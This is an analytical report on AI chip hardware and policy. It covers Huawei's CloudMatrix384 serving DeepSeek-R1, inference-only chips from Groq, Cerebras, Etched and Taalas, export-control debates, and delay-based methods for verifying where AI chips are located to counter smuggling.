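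According to Huawei's paper, the company made its initial design for this network before mixture-of-experts models were widespread, because such a machine takes several years to develop. Huawei therefore didn't design it for DeepSeek. It had a reason to connect many chips whatever models people ran, since it couldn't get chips made on the most advanced production lines. The models that later became popular happened to need this kind of network.

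### How DeepSeek-R1 runs on CloudMatrix384

Huawei and SiliconFlow tested the machine with DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. They used 256 of its chips and divided the work among three pools.

The prefill pool has six groups of 16 chips, and the decode pool has 160 chips. Separating the two stages keeps a long prompt from delaying other users' answers, and it lets operators move chips between the pools when prompts or answers get longer.

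The caching pool stores keys and values from earlier requests in the servers' ordinary memory. If a new prompt begins with text the system has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, the prefill chips can load the stored results. In most data centres, a server reads its own memory about ten times as fast as another server's, so operators try to send each request to the server that holds its cache, even if that server is busy. On CloudMatrix384, every chip can read the whole pool at about the same speed, so any free chip can take the request. When 90% of the prompt was already in the cache, prefill throughput rose to 2.28 times its normal level. With the same share of the prompt cached, the fast network gave up to 1.52 times the throughput of the ordinary data-centre network.

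Each Ascend 910C has two processor dies (separate pieces of silicon), so the decode pool has 320 dies, each holding one expert. Of these dies, 256 hold the ordinary experts, 32 hold extra copies to relieve busy experts, and 32 hold copies of the shared expert, which processes every token. DeepSeek puts two ordinary experts and the shared one on each H800.

A die sends a token by writing it directly into the memory of the die that holds the expert. It first converts the token's numbers to 8 bits, which reduces the message from 14 to 7.5 kilobytes. The paper compares the exchange with DeepSeek's software on H800s:

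| Processors exchanging tokens | Sending tokens out (µs): H800 / CloudMatrix384 | Returning results (µs): H800 / CloudMatrix384 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163 / 116 | 318 / 118 |
| 64 | 186 / 141 | 353 / 150 |
| 256 | 194 / 152 | 360 / 149 |

The system also overlaps communication with computation, as DeepSeek does. This increased decode throughput by only 6–9%, compared with a reported 35% on H100 clusters, because, according to the paper, the faster network left less waiting time to hide. During prefill, separate hardware on Huawei's chip moves the data so that the arithmetic units don't have to, a feature DeepSeek asked chipmakers for.

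The 910C doesn't support FP8 arithmetic, so the team converted DeepSeek's weights to 8-bit whole numbers (INT8). Whole numbers are evenly spaced, while FP8 has finer steps near zero, so small values can lose precision in the conversion. To limit this loss, the team gave each token and each output channel of a weight matrix its own scale and kept sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. On 16 tests, the converted model never scored more than 0.8 percentage points below DeepSeek's official service, and it scored higher on five.

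Throughput per chip was as follows:

| System | Prefill (tokens per second) | Decode (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| CloudMatrix384, projected for perfectly even use of experts | 6,688 | – |
| H800, DeepSeek's public service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's benchmark | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| H100, with the open-source program SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |

The first H800 row is an average over real traffic, so it isn't a fair match for a controlled test. DeepSeek's benchmark is a closer match, though its load may have been unusually even. Against that benchmark, the 910C reaches about 85% of the H800's speed in decode and, if the projection is right, in prefill. The decode tests used different batch sizes, 96 on the 910C and 128 on the H800.

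Huawei and SiliconFlow emphasise that their system produces more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic than any of the others. This measure makes a chip with slow arithmetic look better in decode, because decode speed depends largely on memory bandwidth. The 910C has about 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the H800 has 3.35, and the 910C produces slightly fewer tokens per unit of bandwidth than the H800 benchmark. The companies tested a system they had built, and they took the NVIDIA figures from other teams' publications. The result is still useful, because a chip with about three quarters of the H800's arithmetic speed ran a leading model almost as fast.

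These decode figures are for about 50 milliseconds per token, or 20 tokens per second for each user. With a limit of 15 milliseconds per token, the batch shrank to 8 and throughput fell to 538 tokens per second per chip.

### Newer Huawei systems

Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes. If each has 384 chips, that is more than 384,000 chips. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) says that supernodes let Chinese chips match the computing capacity of systems with advanced NVIDIA chips. This is true of CloudMatrix384 and a GB200 rack if power use is ignored, but NVIDIA now has newer systems.

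Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can in principle join 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets on about 1,000 square metres, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026). The version that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024. Jin (2026), in *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*, a Russian news report, described it as several times as fast as NVIDIA's NVL144, an earlier name for the Vera Rubin rack. For 8-bit arithmetic, that fits only the full-size version:

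| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Atlas 950, exhibited version | Atlas 950, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (PFLOP/s) | 1,260 | about 1,000 | about 8,000 |
| Link bandwidth, both directions (TB/s) | 260 | about 2,000 | 16,300 |

The 260 TB/s figure comes from NVIDIA's datasheet and equals about 3.6 TB/s per chip, more than the 3 TB/s in the company's other specifications for Rubin.

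Huawei says the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* doubts that adoption is fast and notes that the 8,192-chip version isn't on Huawei's website. The possible reasons it gives are short supply and a new chip architecture that requires developers to redesign their software.

The next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. On paper it has 11% of Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic speed, half its memory bandwidth and about 61% of the link bandwidth NVIDIA's datasheet lists for it. Huawei is furthest behind in arithmetic speed, which US thresholds measure, and closest in link bandwidth, which matters most for combining many chips. Huawei will also sell a version for prefill, the 960PR, with a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth. This may help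 Huawei keep scarce fast memory for decode and training, which need it more.

### DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips

There is now strong evidence that DeepSeek's models can run on Huawei chips. DeepSeek launched a preview of V4, adapted for Huawei chips, on 24 April 2026. At the end of September it released Ascend versions of its main software libraries, including those for attention and for exchanging tokens between experts. On 1 December it reported that Ascend 950 chips were handling a substantial part of its traffic for V4.1 Flash. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer arrived at about 138 tokens per second. Most of the input was already cached, so the short wait doesn't show how fast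 the chips process new text. The code also supports NVIDIA's Blackwell, so DeepSeek hasn't committed to Huawei alone.

There is less evidence about training. Huawei says its chips did some of V4's training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, but that could mean anything from a small experiment to a large share of the run. In June, a team led by Huawei claimed to have post-trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The training adjusted all the weights, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training starts from a finished model and usually takes far less computation than pretraining. Feng (2026) noted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, a report on the same work, that Chinese chipmakers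 were still struggling with training.

Pretraining on Ascend chips is possible. Huawei says it used about 6,000 of them to train its own Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion weights and as many experts per layer as DeepSeek-V3. But Pangu isn't among the leading models. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to unnamed industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A competitive V5 trained this way would be much better evidence than anything so far that Ascend chips can train a leading model.

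*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the relationship between the two companies as a trade. DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to show what its chips can do. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang warned of this outcome when he argued against export controls, although pressure from Beijing to use Chinese chips probably contributed to it as well.

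### Is production volume the real limit?

CloudMatrix384 shows that a buyer can make up for slow chips with more chips, more links and more power. The US thresholds cover a chip's speed and density but don't limit how many chips may share a fast network. Even the H800's reduced links were four times as fast as its network cards, so connecting many H800s through a large switched network of those links would have removed much of DeepSeek's bottleneck.

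But making up for slow chips takes a lot of components. CloudMatrix384 uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory per chip, or 3,072 in total, while a GB200 rack uses 576. Huawei needs about 3.3 times as many stacks to do the same amount of arithmetic. If a country can't make or import enough of them, it can't keep compensating for slow chips this way.

For that reason, many supporters of export controls think the number of chips China can make matters more than how good each one is. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of computing power was only a few per cent of NVIDIA's and that this share would shrink. Huawei said in September 2026 that it couldn't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

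Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Part of the supply came from a stockpile of processor dies that TSMC had made before late 2024 for a company that passed them on to Huawei.

SemiAnalysis expected memory to become the tightest constraint once Huawei had used up its foreign stock. It estimated that CXMT, China's main maker of working memory, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. Those chips could together do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 47,000 Rubins, compared with the 40,000 Rubins in NVIDIA's reference design for a single 100-megawatt data centre. But the estimate is more than a year old, and Huawei has since introduced its own memory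 without disclosing how much it can produce.

Huang has criticized the volume argument, saying that AI work can be divided among many machines, so China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them and its plentiful energy. This answers the objection about power but not the one about supply, since someone still has to make the extra chips. A better criticism is that a supply limit is temporary. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment give Chinese companies a reason to expand, and the large gap between the 2025 estimates suggests that Washington may not notice quickly when they succeed. Software may also be holding Huawei back as much as supply is, as Tom's Hardware suggests for the Atlas 950. DeepSeek's published Ascend code reduces that obstacle for everyone who buys Huawei's chips.

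Chip volume is probably the tighter limit for now, given what Huawei says about its own capacity. Limits on each chip still help enforce the limit on volume, because slower chips need more of the scarce memory for the same amount of computing. Limits on each chip would matter much less if China could make as much high-bandwidth memory as it wanted.

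## Chips built only to run models

Huawei's planned 960PR, a chip for prefill, is one of a growing number of accelerators for running trained models. Their designers leave out hardware that today's language models don't need when they answer requests, and use the space and power for hardware they do need. The more a designer leaves out, the more the chip's value depends on models keeping roughly their present form for years.

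### Weights in on-chip memory

Decode is slow on a GPU because the chip has to fetch the weights from HBM for every token. The American startup Groq avoided this by building chips without HBM that keep the weights in SRAM, a much faster memory on the processor itself. SRAM takes up a lot of silicon per byte, so each chip holds very little. Groq's first chip, from 2020, had 230 megabytes.

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes, which would fill 305 of these Groq chips. One NVIDIA H200 has 141 gigabytes, enough for two copies. Each conversation also needs memory for its cache. If the model's cache is as large as Llama 3 70B's, the weights and 50 conversations of about 4,000 tokens take up 135 gigabytes, which still fits on one H200 but needs 587 Groq chips. The cache for a single conversation of 128,000 tokens would need 187 Groq chips.

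In return, each user gets answers much faster. The H200 takes 14.6 milliseconds to read the weights, so at one token per pass it can generate at most about 69 tokens per second for one user. Groq's current chip, the LP30, has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s, according to NVIDIA, which now sells it. The model fits on 140 of these chips, and each reads its share of the weights in 3.3 microseconds.

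Communication between the chips then takes longer than reading the weights. Tensor parallelism requires about two exchanges in each of the 80 layers of a model like Llama 3 70B. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) puts the delay between two chips at 350 nanoseconds, so the roughly 160 exchanges per token take at least 56 microseconds. That would still allow almost 18,000 tokens per second in theory.

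Groq keeps these delays short by making the chip's timing completely predictable. The LP30 has no caches or branch prediction, which make a processor's timing vary from run to run. The compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions, can therefore decide in advance on which clock cycle each number moves, so chips don't have to request data or compete for a link. NVIDIA explains that a chip can also send each 320-byte piece of a result as soon as it is ready, while still computing the rest.

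The company Artificial Analysis has tested a rack of 256 LP30s with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it measured 3,431 tokens per second, about four times the 870 of the next-fastest public service. Tom's Hardware points out that the comparison favours Groq's chip, because the LP30 system was private and handled one request at a time, while many customers shared the other services. The model is also small enough to fit on about 62 chips. A large mixture-of-experts model would need more than a thousand, and Artificial Analysis hasn't published a test at that size.

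The LP30 gains much less than a GPU from serving many users together. By the roofline rule, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of about four tokens with 8-bit weights, compared with about 450 on a Rubin. A full LP30 rack also does 8-bit arithmetic at only a quarter of the speed of a Vera Rubin rack. *Nvidia*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), concludes that Groq's chips aren't economical on their own for serving large numbers of users, but that some customers will pay a high premium for their speed.

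### A chip the size of a wafer

Chipmakers normally print dozens of chips on a silicon wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras, another American company, leaves the wafer whole and wires its 84 sections together. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a total bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s. In *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) calculate that the chip needs only 0.74 FLOP per byte read from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, so even one user can in theory use the whole chip.

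The advertised arithmetic speed of 125 PFLOP/s assumes that the chip can skip seven of every eight operations. If it can't skip any, the speed is 15.6 PFLOP/s, less than the 8-bit speed of one Rubin.

The wafer's main weakness is its connection to other wafers, which carries only 150 GB/s. This is hard to fix because the factory has to print the same pattern on every section. Adding link circuits at the edge would mean adding them in the middle as well, where they couldn't connect to anything outside. Because the connection is slow, Cerebras can't use tensor parallelism across wafers, so it uses pipeline parallelism and needs four wafers for Llama 3 70B. To keep all four busy, it has to process several groups of requests at once, and their caches have to share each wafer's 44 GB of memory with the weights.

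Xie and colleagues consider running DeepSeek V4 on 24 Cerebras systems. They estimate that the same money could buy five NVIDIA GB300 racks, which would have nearly a hundred times as much fast memory. In May 2026, the largest model in full production on Cerebras's public cloud had 120 billion weights, and the service accepted at most 128,000 tokens of context. In a sample of about 432,000 requests from coding agents, the median input was already about 96,000 tokens.

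Even so, OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity. It uses the chips for a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model roughly 14 times as fast as usual, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Xie and colleagues expect developers to design some models for the wafer and give OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark as an example.

Cerebras claims that its newest system, the CS-4, is up to 30 times as fast as GPUs. The claim is about speed per user on one model, compared with GPU systems the company doesn't name. The CS-4 has three wafers with the same amount of memory as before but twice the clock speed.

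### Fixing the architecture, then the weights

The American startup Etched went further and designed a chip, Sohu, that runs only transformers. Like a GPU, it uses HBM, but it leaves out much of the circuitry that lets a GPU run other kinds of programs, to make room for more matrix units. When Etched announced the chip in June 2024, it said a server with eight Sohus could process more than 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 70B. At 140 billion FLOP per token, each chip would have to sustain almost 9 PFLOP/s, more than four times the H100's 8-bit peak. Etched offered no independent test to support its claim. The company said its chips would be useless if another architecture replaced the transformer.

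Taalas, a Canadian startup, builds chips that can each run only one model. On an ordinary chip, each weight travels from memory to a multiplier that accepts any number. Taalas makes the weights part of the circuit, so the chip never fetches them. Its first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, the company's chief executive, claims that the HC1 generates 17,000 tokens per second for each user, costs a twentieth as much to build as current systems and uses a tenth of the power.

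The buyer can change the context length and adjust the model's behaviour by adding small sets of extra weights (low-rank adapters), but can't replace the model. Taalas also stored some of the weights in 3 bits and others in 6, which made the model worse. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on the chip's evaluation, says the loss of quality is clear.

Another problem is that a large model would have to be split across several chips. The HC1 is nearly as large as a single-piece chip can be, yet it holds only 8 billion weights. At that density, Taalas would have to make nine different chips for a 70-billion-weight model, each holding a different part of it.

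The speeds that companies and testers report for one user vary widely:

| Chip or system | Model | Tokens per second | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, earlier chip | Llama 3.1 8B | about 600 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 8B | about 2,000 | Artificial Analysis |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | about 17,000 | Taalas |
| Groq LP30 rack | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
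| Groq LP30 rack | Gemma 4 31B | 10,996 | NVIDIA |
| Cerebras CS-4 | GPT-OSS-120B | more than 4,400 | Cerebras |

Taalas's speed claim is easier to believe than most company claims, because anyone can try the chip through a public demonstration. Simon Willison, a software developer, tried it and wrote that it was so fast that a video of it would look like a screenshot (Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). The cost and power figures are much harder to check from outside the company.

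### NVIDIA's deal with Groq

In September 2025 NVIDIA announced its own inference chip, the Rubin CPX, designed to handle prefill using GDDR7, a cheaper kind of memory than HBM. Three months later NVIDIA paid Groq $20 billion to license its technology and hired most of Groq's engineers. By March 2026 the Rubin CPX had disappeared from NVIDIA's presentations, though ServeTheHome notes that NVIDIA never officially cancelled it.

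Patel and colleagues think regulators would probably have blocked an outright purchase of Groq, given NVIDIA's market share. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued that NVIDIA had effectively acquired the company.

NVIDIA sells the LP30 as an addition to its GPUs, and says the racks entered full production in August 2026. The two kinds of chip can share the work in several ways:

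- The GPUs read the prompt and pass the key-value cache to the LP30s, which write the whole answer.
- The GPUs keep the cache and do the attention step for each new token, while the LP30s do the plain layers or experts. This suits both chips, since the cache needs a lot of memory and the other layers do the same fixed calculation every time.
- The LP30s run a small model that guesses the next few tokens, and the GPUs check all the guesses in one pass of the large model.

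NVIDIA says a model with two trillion weights runs about three to five times as fast on these arrangements as on Rubin GPUs alone. No outside measurement supports this yet.

AMD is taking a similar approach. In July it agreed to combine its GPUs with Cerebras's wafers, and AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it would buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. These deals suggest that the largest chip companies see specialised chips as a supplement to GPUs. Combining the two also makes it less risky to design chips for today's model architecture, because the GPUs can run any part of a new model that the specialised chips can't.

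### Why specialised chips age quickly

Hooker estimates that developing a chip takes two to three years, so designers have to guess what models will look like several years ahead. Groq took even longer. Its second chip never reached customers because its links couldn't run at the planned speed, so six years passed between the first chip's design and full production of the third.

Groq's basic design survived this delay, though. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) says that Groq originally designed it for convolutional networks. It could later run language models because it specialises in how it stores and schedules numbers, which most neural networks can use. Peng (2025), in a doctoral thesis on inference chips, finds similar flexibility in a proposed design that keeps all weights in on-chip memory. Peng calculates that a model costs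 1.1 to 1.5 times as much per token to run on a chip optimised for another model as on one optimised for it.

A chip that runs only transformers is riskier. Large hybrid models, such as those from NVIDIA and Alibaba, mix attention with Mamba-2 or linear attention, so a transformer-only chip may not be able to run them even if transformers remain successful.

Changes in number formats and the growth of models and prompts have already made these chips look dated, sooner than any replacement for the transformer has. The LP30 lacks NVIDIA's 4-bit format, which has become common for running models, and NVIDIA plans to add it in the next version. Taalas used its own 3-bit format because no standard one existed when it began its design. Larger models and longer prompts hurt chips with little memory most.

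Taalas's answer is to make new chips faster. Bajic says the company can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. The HC1 came out in February 2026 with a model from July 2024, but that gap doesn't disprove the claim, because Taalas had to develop the underlying technology first. If Taalas produced a chip for a leading model within two months of the model's release, that would be good evidence for the claim. Even then, a buyer would have to want to use that model for long enough to justify the price of the chip.

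### Can AI shorten chip design?

If AI tools made chip design much faster, specialising would be less risky. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, an inference-only chip it developed with Broadcom. OpenAI said that going from design to production took nine months and that its own models sped up the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who tested the chip at OpenAI's invitation, count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to sending the finished design to the factory. They call this extremely fast and describe the chip's performance as industry-leading, which is unusual for a company's first chip.

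Google's first TPU took 15 months without AI tools, but it was a much simpler chip, and the times for it and Jalapeño are probably measured from different starting points. We can't tell from OpenAI's announcement how much AI models helped, because we don't know how long Jalapeño would have taken without them.

The best-known research on the subject is a 2021 paper in *Nature* by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google, who used reinforcement learning to decide where a chip's large blocks of circuitry should go. Their program places the blocks one at a time and is scored on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. They reported that in less than six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took human experts months.

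Other researchers dispute this. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did better. Google's researchers replied that Cheng's team had skipped a step the method relies on, training the program on earlier layouts, and had used far less computing power. Critics answered that Google hadn't released the data needed to repeat its results.

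Google says it has used the method for several generations of TPU. That is good evidence that its engineers find the method useful, but not that it beats the best alternatives. Layout is also only one step. Engineers still have to check the design and write software for it, and manufacturing takes months, so even a perfect layout tool would leave most of the delay.

### Should inference chips face lighter rules?

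If chip controls are meant to limit who can build frontier models, there is a reasonable case for lighter rules on chips that can't train them. More people could then use AI, and officials could focus on the hardware that matters most.

Most chips said to be unable to train models can do so, but inefficiently. Training uses the same matrix products as inference but needs much more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes for every weight, including the master copy and the running averages that guide each update. For 70 billion weights, that is about 1,120 gigabytes, or the memory of four Rubins or 2,240 LP30s. Training on LP30s would be very wasteful, but a rule based on this would have to specify how wasteful training must be for a chip to count as inference-only. Cerebras's wafers are even harder to classify because, according to StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*, the company markets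 the CS-4 for both training and inference.

The stronger objection to a rule that ignores inference chips is that running models also gives a country or company important capabilities. Whoever can run more copies of a model can use it to do more research, write more software or attempt more cyberattacks. And reasoning models give better answers when they can write more tokens first.

Inference chips can also speed up training. If a reinforcement-learning run spent 70% of its time generating attempts at tasks, and separate inference chips did that part five times as fast, the run would take 44% of the original time without any additional training chips. Chips like Groq's would provide a smaller gain if the developer cared mainly about total output, because they are best at serving a few users quickly.

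US export rules don't distinguish between training and inference chips. The LP30's total processing performance is about 9,600, so exporting it to China requires a licence. But the January 2026 policy's limit of 6,500 GB/s on memory bandwidth seems to count only DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. The LP30's 150,000 GB/s comes from SRAM, so it would apparently meet that limit. It would still not qualify under the policy, which requires a chip to have already been on sale in the United States in January.

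SRAM chips could also weaken the controls on HBM, which currently limit how many accelerators China can make. Newer factories give little advantage in SRAM, because its cells have almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras fitted 40 gigabytes on a wafer with a 7-nanometre process and only 44 with the next one. A Chinese company could therefore build such a chip with older equipment and without any HBM. It would need far more silicon for each model, however, and China is also short of advanced factory capacity. The approach might still be worthwhile for uses where speed matters most.

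The case for lighter rules is strongest for chips like Taalas's. Their main weights can't change, so they can't train a new model, and they are a poor fit for reinforcement learning, which normally needs attempts from the latest version of the model. A regulator would also know which model each chip runs. But adapters could change how the model behaves and perhaps override its safety training, and the chip could produce large amounts of text for training other models. A sensible exemption would therefore depend on what the built-in model can do. A chip running Llama 3.1 8B would be easy to exempt because anyone can already download that model.

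## Checking where a chip is

Export limits achieve little if buyers outside China pass restricted chips on to Chinese customers. US officials have caught some of this smuggling, but they usually lose track of a chip once a reseller has it. A location check could help by measuring how quickly a chip answers a message over the internet. No other control that relies on functions built into chips is as close to general use.

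### How restricted chips reach China

Chip smuggling usually starts with a legal export. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

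Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates are rough. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled in 2024. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips reached China in three months, a rate of $4 billion a year.

If most of the 140,000 chips were H100s, their combined arithmetic speed was about 90% of that of Huawei's entire 2025 output by the lower estimate (200,000 chips), and less than a quarter by the higher one (800,000). NVIDIA says the diversion that authorities and journalists have found is very small compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But the known cases are only a lower bound on the total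 amount of diversion.

The US Justice Department has brought several prosecutions over chip smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions three Chinese nationals indicted in November 2025 for allegedly sending chips through Thailand and Malaysia, and three people charged in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars.

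The March case appears to be the one that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes, against three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men had already shipped servers to China illegally when inspectors came to check on the servers. The men allegedly put out non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

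Reports about DeepSeek and the Singapore company Megaspeed have drawn the most attention in Congress. A House select committee concluded that DeepSeek had developed its model with restricted NVIDIA chips, according to Asianet Newsable. Singapore has charged three men with fraud, reportedly because of evidence that chips were going from Singapore to DeepSeek. In its own account, DeepSeek mentions only H800s, which NVIDIA could sell to China until late 2023.

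IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, an NVIDIA customer, in 2024 and asked for NVIDIA's sales records in May 2025, and that NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. NVIDIA had been unable to inspect some of the shipments. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is also investigating, but NVIDIA says it has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. Megaspeed says it obeys export law.

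Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026)). He still didn't believe Megaspeed was responsible, and blamed leaks further along a complicated supply chain.

That supply chain makes diversion hard to see. NVIDIA sells some chips directly and others through server makers and distributors, who often sell to smaller resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under US rules, NVIDIA is responsible for what happens after a resale only if it knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips. It must follow up on warning signs and can't deliberately avoid learning about them. Even so, a company that tracks its chips more closely takes on more legal responsibility, so it has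 little reason to do this voluntarily.

### What a delay can and cannot prove

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips. GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and a smuggler can fake them (AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Most proposals use the travel time of a message instead:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
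2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key. A valid signature shows which chip answered, and because the number was random, the answer can't be a recording.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

If the round trip takes time $t$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the chip can be no further away than

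$$d = \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

In optical fibre, $v$ is about 200,000 km/s, or two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round trip therefore allows another 100 km. Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is in Singapore, about 310 km away:

| Round trip | Maximum distance | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip isn't in Kuala Lumpur, but it isn't in China either |
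| 5 ms | 500 km | The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur and can't be in China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection, or in Shenzhen |

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, because a signal can't exceed its maximum speed. But a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the owner can add delay. A landmark in Shenzhen, for example, couldn't prove that a chip isn't in China, since a nearby chip could delay its reply. A regulator therefore has to ask owners to prove that their chips are where they should be. If an owner can't, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

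Each landmark adds another circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The time the chip spends signing counts as travel time, so 3 milliseconds of signing would add 300 km to every radius.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical outline based on an earlier IAPS paper, describes a system in which each landmark measures the round-trip time about 20 times and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can only lengthen the trip. The system flags a chip only if readings remain suspicious for hours or days. Chip owners have to let the messages through their firewalls, which normally block them.

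Real messages also take detours and wait in routers, so the circles are usually too large. To shrink them, the outline has landmarks send messages to each other and record how far messages usually get in a given time. This makes the check more precise but easier to cheat. If messages typically covered only 60 km per millisecond of round-trip time, the system would place a chip that replied in 10 milliseconds within 600 km. A smuggler who leased a direct fibre line could reply that fast from 1,000 km away. Radio links are faster still, at up to 150 km per millisecond, but even at that speed a 5-millisecond reply to Singapore couldn't come from China.

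### How accurate are the trials?

Researchers tested delay-based location on ordinary computers before anyone proposed it for AI chips. A 2022 study located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) reports similar accuracy for a large part of the area it covered, mainly in the United States.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried it on rented AI chips. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world, for the two more precise tests in this table:

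| Test | Landmarks that gave usable results | Smallest circle (radius) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, machine said to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Ruled out nine distant cities but not Reykjavik |
| NVIDIA B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the stated site, all 11 false sites ruled out |
| NVIDIA V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the stated site, all 11 false sites ruled out |

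Accuracy depended mainly on how close the nearest landmark was. The round trip between the B200 and its nearest landmark took 0.79 milliseconds, while the nearest usable landmark to the V100 was much further away. In the B200 test, the researchers discarded a 169th device that gave an impossibly short time, probably because its registered position was wrong. A regulator would therefore have to verify the positions of its own landmarks.

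An error of 100 or even 300 km in locating a chip is acceptable in Malaysia or Singapore, which are about 2,000 km from China. It could be too much in Taiwan, which is about 130 km from the mainland at the closest point. The outline recommends more landmarks near such borders, or satellite signals with built-in protection against forgery.

These results are encouraging, but the owners of the rented machines weren't trying to hide them, and the test didn't use the chips' secret keys. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype on NVIDIA's H100 that does rely on the chip's identity. There is good evidence that timing can place a cooperative machine in the right country, but much less evidence about how well the whole system would work on thousands of chips whose owners want to cheat.

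### Attestation and Fleet Intelligence

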